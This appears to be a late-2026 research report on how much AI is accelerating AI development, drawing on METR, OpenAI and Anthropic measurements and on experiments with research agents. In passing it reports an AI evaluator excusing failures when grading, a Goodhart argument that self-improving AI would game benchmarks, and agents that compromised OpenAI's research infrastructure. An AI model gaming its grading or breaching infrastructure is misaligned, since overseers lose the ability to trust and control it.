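Judging an entire program is harder still. The Qwen Team asked an AI evaluator to pick the best of up to four versions of a program, then checked its choices against the original project's tests. With its first improved set of instructions, the evaluator chose correctly 58% of the time. It sometimes read the code without running it, repaired bugs before scoring or excused failures. Better instructions raised its accuracy to 67%, but even more detailed ones reduced it to 60%. An evaluator that picks the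 wrong version a third of the time can help a company choose training examples, but it could mislead an agent trained against it for long.

Companies can also get expert judgement cheaply from engineers who already use their agents, because an engineer who says "no, revert it" is grading the work. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 records of its engineers' sessions and used a model to label the engineers' reactions. Excluding opening requests, 20% of messages were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next request.

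Training on these reactions improved scores on all five coding benchmarks tested, compared with ordinary training on the same sessions. Scores rose from 14.8% to 28.1% on one internal benchmark and from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that learning from people's reactions can also improve work that tests measure.

Gains from rubrics can also carry over to other tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes training on instructions that experts had broken into small, separate criteria. This training improved the results of models ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on agent benchmarks they had not trained on. In another experiment, a mix of checkable problems and open-ended questions graded by rubric worked better than either alone.

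Fixed criteria may not suit every answer, so *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a model compare two answers and adapt the criteria to them, following a set of general principles. This is more flexible but relies more on the grading model's judgement. None of these methods can yet grade a month of original research.

### Exact grading in mathematics, slow grading in research

A proof that passes a formal proof checker is almost certainly correct, so the checker can pick out one correct proof from an enormous number of failures. Suppose instead that a grader passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, about 105 wrong proofs would pass for every correct one, and a mathematician would have to read them all.

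Computers can check mathematical proofs, so AI companies can run thousands of agents on a hard problem without having people check each attempt. AI systems proved major open results in 2026, and computers checked the proofs. AI can also translate older mathematics into a form that computers can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 agents did this for an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Each translated result gives agents more material to build on.

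One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that practice on them transfers less well to other abilities.

AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker. Suppose a researcher proposes a new training method in March. A small experiment may look promising within a week, but the company might not use the method in a large model until September. By then the company will have changed many other things, so it may be unable to tell how much the method helped. If an agent had to wait three months for each round of grades, 100 training steps would take 25 years.

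A supporter of the software-only intelligence explosion hypothesis suggested a way round this in a 2025 discussion on the newsletter Interconnects. A company could reward agents for ideas that improve small models, or for predicting the results of training runs, and hope the skill carries over to larger models. The newsletter's author doubted that recent gains were making models better at scientific reasoning and intuition. The proposal would give quick grades, but an agent might learn tricks that work only on small models. Tests of research judgement can show whether the skill carries over.

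### Will AI improve mainly at what companies can measure?

*The Goodhart Singularity* takes its title from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would raise its benchmark scores without improving as much at real work. It could not easily discover this gap, because its only evidence would be the same benchmarks. Human researchers have a similar weakness, since they like problems with a clear number to improve.

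METR's finding about SWE-bench, which Reed uses as an example, supports the claim that scores can overstate ability. But Reed's argument also requires that ability stop improving, or improve much more slowly, as scores rise, and METR's evidence for that is weak. Adjusted approval by maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

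Approval rose even though the tests didn't measure everything that the maintainers cared about. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. This shows that companies can improve things that a popular benchmark misses. It doesn't prove that code quality improved as a by-product of better test scores, because Anthropic may have trained for it directly.

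The main reply to Reed is that skills generalise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. In a simulation of a two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically for robotics. The result shows that skills can spread to a subject very different from coding. It is weaker evidence that they spread to work that is hard to grade, because a computer can easily check whether a robot has finished a task.

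A reader of Reed's essay adds that generalisation may come suddenly. Researchers have seen small networks memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly start to solve new ones, an effect called grokking. Limited transfer today might therefore be a poor predictor of later transfer, though the reader concedes that nobody knows how much training a sudden change would take.

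Reed's argument is weakest for coding, as he accepts, because AI companies use their own coding agents, and their engineers can notice within days if a model with better scores writes worse code. But if an agent proposes worse research ideas, the company may not find out until it has put months of work and computing power into them.

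## How much has AI coding sped up AI research so far?

By October 2026, AI had probably sped up Anthropic's progress in building better models by somewhat less than a factor of two. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought they were getting about 12 times as much done. Both figures could be roughly right, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. But people also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Outsiders know much less about the speed-up at other companies.

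### The limit on what faster coding can do

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed-up is:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% as long, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

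| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Sceptics have used this argument against AI 2027, whose forecasters guess that a superhuman coder would make software progress about five times as fast. According to Amdahl's law, a fivefold speedup requires coding to be at least 80% of the work, which seems too high for a job that also includes designing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results.

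The usual reply is that researchers work differently when code is quick to write. Suppose a training run fails and there are two possible explanations. If a program to test them would take a week to write, the researchers might spend two days arguing about which is more likely. If an agent can write the program in an hour, they'll just run the test. Faster coding then reduces the time spent arguing, which was part of the half of the work that AI supposedly couldn't speed up.

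Code can replace only so much. Researchers usually learn less from the tenth extra test than from the first, and someone has to read the results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use agents, OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

### Timing developers with and without AI

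The most direct way to measure a speed-up is a randomised trial, which randomly decides when a developer may use AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still relevant because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating their own speed-up.

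In a follow-up trial that METR (2026) published in February, developers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took only 4% less time. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Developers who now rely on AI may refuse to join a trial that could forbid it, or may withhold the tasks where AI would help most. This leaves the trial with the people and tasks that AI helps least. METR considered this problem severe, and it will get worse as developers become less willing to work without AI.

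Researchers can estimate the speedup from records of agents' work without forbidding anyone to use AI. METR's Amy Deng studied 5,305 records of METR staff using Claude Code, but treated the estimate as an upper limit on the productivity gain, according to METR's summary. Adding up the hours a person would have needed overstates the time saved, because people hand over the tasks that suit an agent, including some they would never have done themselves.

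### What eight times as much code implies

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. (To merge code is to add it to the company's shared codebase.)

That doesn't mean eight times as much research. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa applied standard economic assumptions to that figure and estimated that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

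In a simple version of the calculation, if each research result needed the same amount of code as before, eight times the code would mean eight times the results. But if coding used to be half the work, making it eight times faster would less than double the output, by Amdahl's law. So either the code has become longer without doing more, or researchers are using more code for each result, as the reply to the sceptics predicts.

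Economists often use a Cobb–Douglas function to model two inputs that can partly replace each other. If coding originally took a share *s* of researchers' time, then eight times the code raises research output by a factor of 8^*s*. That is 2.8 if coding was half the work, 2 if it was a third and 1.7 if it was a quarter. The result depends heavily on how easily code replaces other work. With coding at half, raising the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 2 raises the factor from 1.8 to 3.7.

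The gain depends much more on whether each line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa assumes that new code has the same quality and verbosity as code from before 2025. If half of the new lines are padding or unneeded tests, the eightfold increase in code is effectively fourfold, and the gain falls from 2.8 to 2 if coding is half the work, or from 2 to 1.6 if it is a third.

These are labour speed-ups, so the progress speed-up would be smaller still.

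### Asking the engineers

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger speed-ups. According to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, an Anthropic system card (the report a company publishes with a new model) gave a median speed-up of 2 times for the heaviest users and a mean above 3. Staff later reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Indian Express, METR put the speed-up from the best internal model in autumn 2026 at about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls.

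Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that people underrate how strong a claim of fourfold productivity is. If the claim is true, Anthropic should be just as happy with no AI at all if its employees got four hours of work done in every hour, including hours spent in meetings, reading and thinking. The author thought this very unlikely, but if it were true, their median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

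One explanation is that people who have just started using a new model remember the tasks that used to fill their week and now take minutes, and think less about the work that now takes up their time. For example, if coding was half of an engineer's work and is now 12 times faster, the engineer is only 1.8 times as fast overall, but might easily report being 12 times as productive.

In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey as evidence that the risk was low. METR thought the survey was weak evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people answer such questions very inaccurately.

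Better survey questions may help. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked in three different ways how much AI tools had increased the value of people's work. It also asked how much people would need to be paid to give the tools up, and how much they spent on them. Someone who claims AI makes them ten times as productive but would give it up for a small sum is probably overestimating the gain.

If staff exaggerated by the same factor each time, their real speed-up doubled between the two surveys, even if 6 and 12 are both too high. Nobody knows whether they did, and the later group may have exaggerated more because they were using a more impressive model.

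### What OpenAI has counted

According to OpenAI's own figures, by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.) Counting eight hours as a workday, agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did.

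If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, agents would make the organisation's labour 4.1 times as large. An agent often gets more done in an hour than a person would, but it fails a lot, and it does some work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. The figure of 3.1 could therefore overstate or understate how much agents help researchers.

Other measures are closer to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, which would let people run more experiments even without agents. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels where they seek technical help, and several teams saw fewer people at their office hours. One of those teams stopped holding office hours so it could work on other improvements.

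OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Research and infrastructure code made up the largest share of the output in January. By August every category had grown, with large increases in technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

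From January to July, the agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once.

OpenAI's second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), counts only tasks that agents finish unaided. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was now using $2,400 of AI a day, four times the August figure.

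Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If a failed attempt is useless, the researcher still has to do the whole task by hand. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes 2 hours 39 minutes of the researcher's time, so the agent makes the researcher 1.1 times as fast. At 46%, the speed-up is 1.5 times, and at 79% it is 3.1. Success rates therefore have to be quite high before agents save much time, unless failed attempts are partly useful.

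It is hard to tell from either account how large the real gains are. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which could hide some progress. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much its overall progress has sped up. It says only that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as measures like these.

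Agents have also interrupted OpenAI's research. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models because early tests suggested they might have critical hacking abilities. The number of chips assigned to Astra fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so total chip use in the training work OpenAI examined hardly changed.

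### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far, because it starts from how fast the models improved and then examines how much AI contributed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on agents and internal survey results.

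Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had expected a smaller speedup. It had reasoned that good ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on more compute, so a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else.

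#### How much faster the models improved

The main public evidence is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

The interval doesn't account for all of METR's choices about how to analyse the data. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that the all-developer estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

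An earlier attempt to measure the acceleration shows how much the choice of start date can matter. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it calculated how much faster its models' scores had grown after a chosen date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that if the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, because Mythos Preview's large jump then makes up nearly the whole period.

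By October, METR had more data, including three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. With these models included, the estimate rose to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card. They also make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress then returned to its old pace, which Zvi Mowshowitz notes someone could argue by looking only at public models.

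#### How much of it was due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR considers the 80% figure substantially uncertain and says other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them, but other possibilities remain, such as the growth in research compute that Tadepalli has emphasised. If Anthropic's researchers had many more chips for experiments, they would have found more improvements even without agents.

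A change in training methods might also have contributed. Epoch AI found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models can't easily explain an acceleration from October 2025, since Anthropic had been training them for months by then. But they could have made the acceleration look larger, because part of METR's baseline predates them. METR lists an unusually slow early period as one reason its estimate could be too high.

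Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR can say publicly that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but it has repeatedly found such evidence unreliable.

#### No bottleneck in sight

METR looked for anything that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months and found no significant limit from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

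The finding is about whether progress can continue, and progress could continue for a year without getting faster. METR still thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration, because it saw neither a bottleneck nor strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether a bottleneck was far away or just over a year off.

#### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's roughly 100-page report, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how it fits together. As a result, METR says, the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

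Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The acceleration could be lower than METR's estimate if AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers makes the models look better than they are. It could be higher because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful the models have become in practice. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores, which makes new models harder to compare.

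### What Anthropic had said, and how it replied

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

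METR judged that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of capability improvement from before AI contributed much. Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities improve that fast, or it expects them to, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

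In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed it (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied for the company that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

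Kaplan's article in December supports part of METR's account. If better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capabilities, as Kaplan says, progress could plausibly speed up without faster growth in training compute. Kaplan also works for Anthropic, so the article isn't an independent check.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have more than doubled the researchers' speed. Cotra estimates this speedup in three steps.

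The first step is to separate software's contribution to progress from that of compute. Suppose better software used to provide half of all progress and more training compute provided the other half. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If software used to provide two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

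The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays the same, the labour required grows with the square of the speedup, so making software progress two to three times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months researchers need still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times, though it could be much higher or lower.

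A tenfold speed-up of this kind helps more than having ten times as many staff, because people in large teams spend time coordinating and get in each other's way. Cotra compares the speed-up to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

The result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, but it only weakly confirms their figure. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower, and Cotra's answer changes a lot with its assumptions. For example, if experiment compute had also grown to twice its expected level, the 4 to 9 times in the second step would fall to 2 to 4.5. In a July note for METR, Kwa guessed that speeding up labour by a factor of only about 3.5 would double overall progress.

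Whatever the exact speedup, people still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

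## Can AI do the parts of research that are not coding?

By late 2026, the best AI agents could design experiments at least as well as human experts when a clear score measured the agents' progress. They did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether a result was good enough, and they rarely abandoned a failing approach. Nobody knows how well they choose research questions, because people choose the questions in most tests.

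### The six steps of a research project

Suppose a company's coding agent tends to give up halfway through long tasks, and a researcher wants to fix this. The table below divides the project into six steps. Its last column draws on two studies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments when another agent does all the coding.

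| Step | In this project | How agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Is this problem worth a month of work and chips? | Not tested: people chose the questions |
| Forming a hypothesis | The agent gives up because it rarely practised tasks longer than an hour | Well: their first ideas resembled the experts' own |
| Designing an experiment | Train two copies of a small model and give one of them more long tasks | As well as experts with a clear score, much worse without one |
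| Implementing it | Write the code, start the training runs, fix the crashes | Well, with almost no human help |
| Interpreting the results | One copy finishes 4% more tasks, which could be luck | Worse than experts at telling a real gain from luck |
| Deciding whether to continue | Try a larger model, redesign the test or drop the idea | Badly: they almost never started again |

### Six days with an open question

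Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main AI conferences. One was about how a language model's "personas" are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

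The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, credit for renting chips, its own computer and full access to the web. It could send drafts to several AI reviewing tools and start other agents to help.

The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the tables paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). They said the data and experiments were poorly justified, the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and the writing was so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

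The agents did much better at the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People had to step in only for practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the software that ran the agents, granting a one-day extension and asking the agents to rewrite the papers more readably.

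The reviewers also found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but the personas agent found that training a model only on the *style* of such answers didn't have this effect.

### How the agents went wrong

Both papers describe the agents' first hypotheses as reasonable and similar to the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and dropped a hypothesis as soon as it failed such a test. They were left with their weakest ideas because they had tested the most ambitious ones first.

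A small test often misses a real effect. If a good idea passes a test only 30% of the time, an agent that tests each idea once throws away 70% of its good ideas. If it ran three independent tests of each idea and kept those that passed at least one, it would throw away only 34%. The agents had plenty of time for more tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

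The agents also used good advice badly. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. But the reviews listed serious flaws alongside small ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiment. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

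Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, although both could check the balance at any time. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which the agents had been told about, so the conference would have rejected the papers without a review.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had cheated by hiding or misrepresenting experiments to make a paper look better. The agents gave up their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them, but they couldn't work out what to do next.

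### What two papers can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time, which was the median forecast of the collaborators surveyed beforehand, would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Conference reviewing is unreliable even without these problems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are far below the acceptance threshold, so a more generous reviewer would probably not have changed the outcome.

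The logs are better evidence than the scores because the same mistakes recurred in two trial runs and again when the team gave the tables question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own software. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a real dataset to work with, but it too ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

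No human team worked under the same conditions. The original researchers had months, and a good research group might also write a poor paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't have helped agents that left so much of their budget unused. That is a fair point about these agents, but the models are from mid-2026, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Even at the time, the team couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

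It's also unclear how much these failures matter for an intelligence explosion. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving an agreed-upon score. If it depends mostly on improving scores, agents could speed up progress a great deal even if they never write a good conference paper.

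### Designing experiments for a known score

To test this second kind of work, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for pretraining or fine-tuning an existing model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code, and the model then reads the agent's report and decides what to try next. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

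Twenty-four human experts, who had recently been at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, also used the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the model is compared with the best attempt. The main measure is how much less computing the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert uses 40 hours of computing and the model uses 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2.

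Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The models' final scores, however, grew at a steady rate, doubling about every 15 months relative to the expert's result. Both trends can hold because progress on a fixed problem slows as the easy gains run out. If an expert needs 20 of the 40 hours to gain the last few per cent, a model that does slightly better early on can save half the compute. The multiplier therefore makes small improvements look large, but it is the more useful measure if experiment compute is scarce.

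The tasks are much tidier than most research, since the model always knows how its work will be scored and usually gets a score within ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn made four of them messier by hiding the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance, and no experts attempted the messier versions, so experts might have struggled with them too. If hiding the scoring method does halve the multiplier for every model, it sets agents back by only about three months at the recent rate of progress.

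Experts were still better at interpreting results. The best of them first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. If identical runs differ by two points, a one-point improvement means very little. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Claude Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely cancelled one partway through because the idea looked bad.

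Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It found none with a genuinely new component. It found none among the experts' submissions either: 20% of those followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. A 40-hour problem with a clear score may not require invention, so the test can't show whether people are more inventive than models.

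Outside the test, invention still seems rare. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that attempts to have AI train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. In the same article, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and opposes building such systems, said AI companies were now much closer to those leaps.

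### Picking the better idea

Researchers also have to judge ideas before anyone tests them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

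Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and every other model scored close enough to 50% that it could have been guessing. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Baig and colleagues estimated that human researchers would match the answers 77% of the time. For that estimate, they took each proposal's score from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference set the answer.

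The models did badly partly because they misunderstood the task. When both proposals in a pair were written for the same question, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. If the two results come from the same set-up, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. A bias this consistent should be easier to fix than a general inability to judge research.

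TASTE compares models with what people prefer. Those people may be wrong, and no one carried out the proposals to see which worked. Jaffe and Sherburn measure results, so theirs is the stronger test of whether a model makes good choices.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on smaller decisions, taken from long research and engineering tasks at points where the work could go one of two ways. A model gets credit only if it picks the right option twice, with the options in a different order each time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%. Tossing a coin each time would score 25%, and picking an option at random and sticking with it would score 50%, so the model did better than chance on either measure but is far from reliable.

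Other tests can only measure the quality of an idea indirectly, and each measure they use has obvious flaws. TastyBench asked models to predict which of 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models had gathered citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. But no humans took the test, and the models saw only short summaries of the papers. Citations also depend on fashion and on how well known the authors are.

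*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conference reviewers' scores for 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submitted papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closest to testing how well AI chooses research questions. It gives agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and compares what they propose with what people published in 2026. An agent would therefore do badly on this test if it proposed something better than what researchers actually chose.

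Using AI judges instead doesn't solve the problem. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed 415 follow-up experiments to published papers, and two models searched the literature to see which were new. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 93% as distinct from existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol classified 72% that way. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a company rewarded agents for novelty, what the agents learned would depend heavily on which model judged them.

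### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, gives the company's first published figures for the share of its AI R&D done by AI. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes little difference.

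Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. None was at AL5, where the AI would also have to find the problem, decide what to do about it and deploy the solution by itself.

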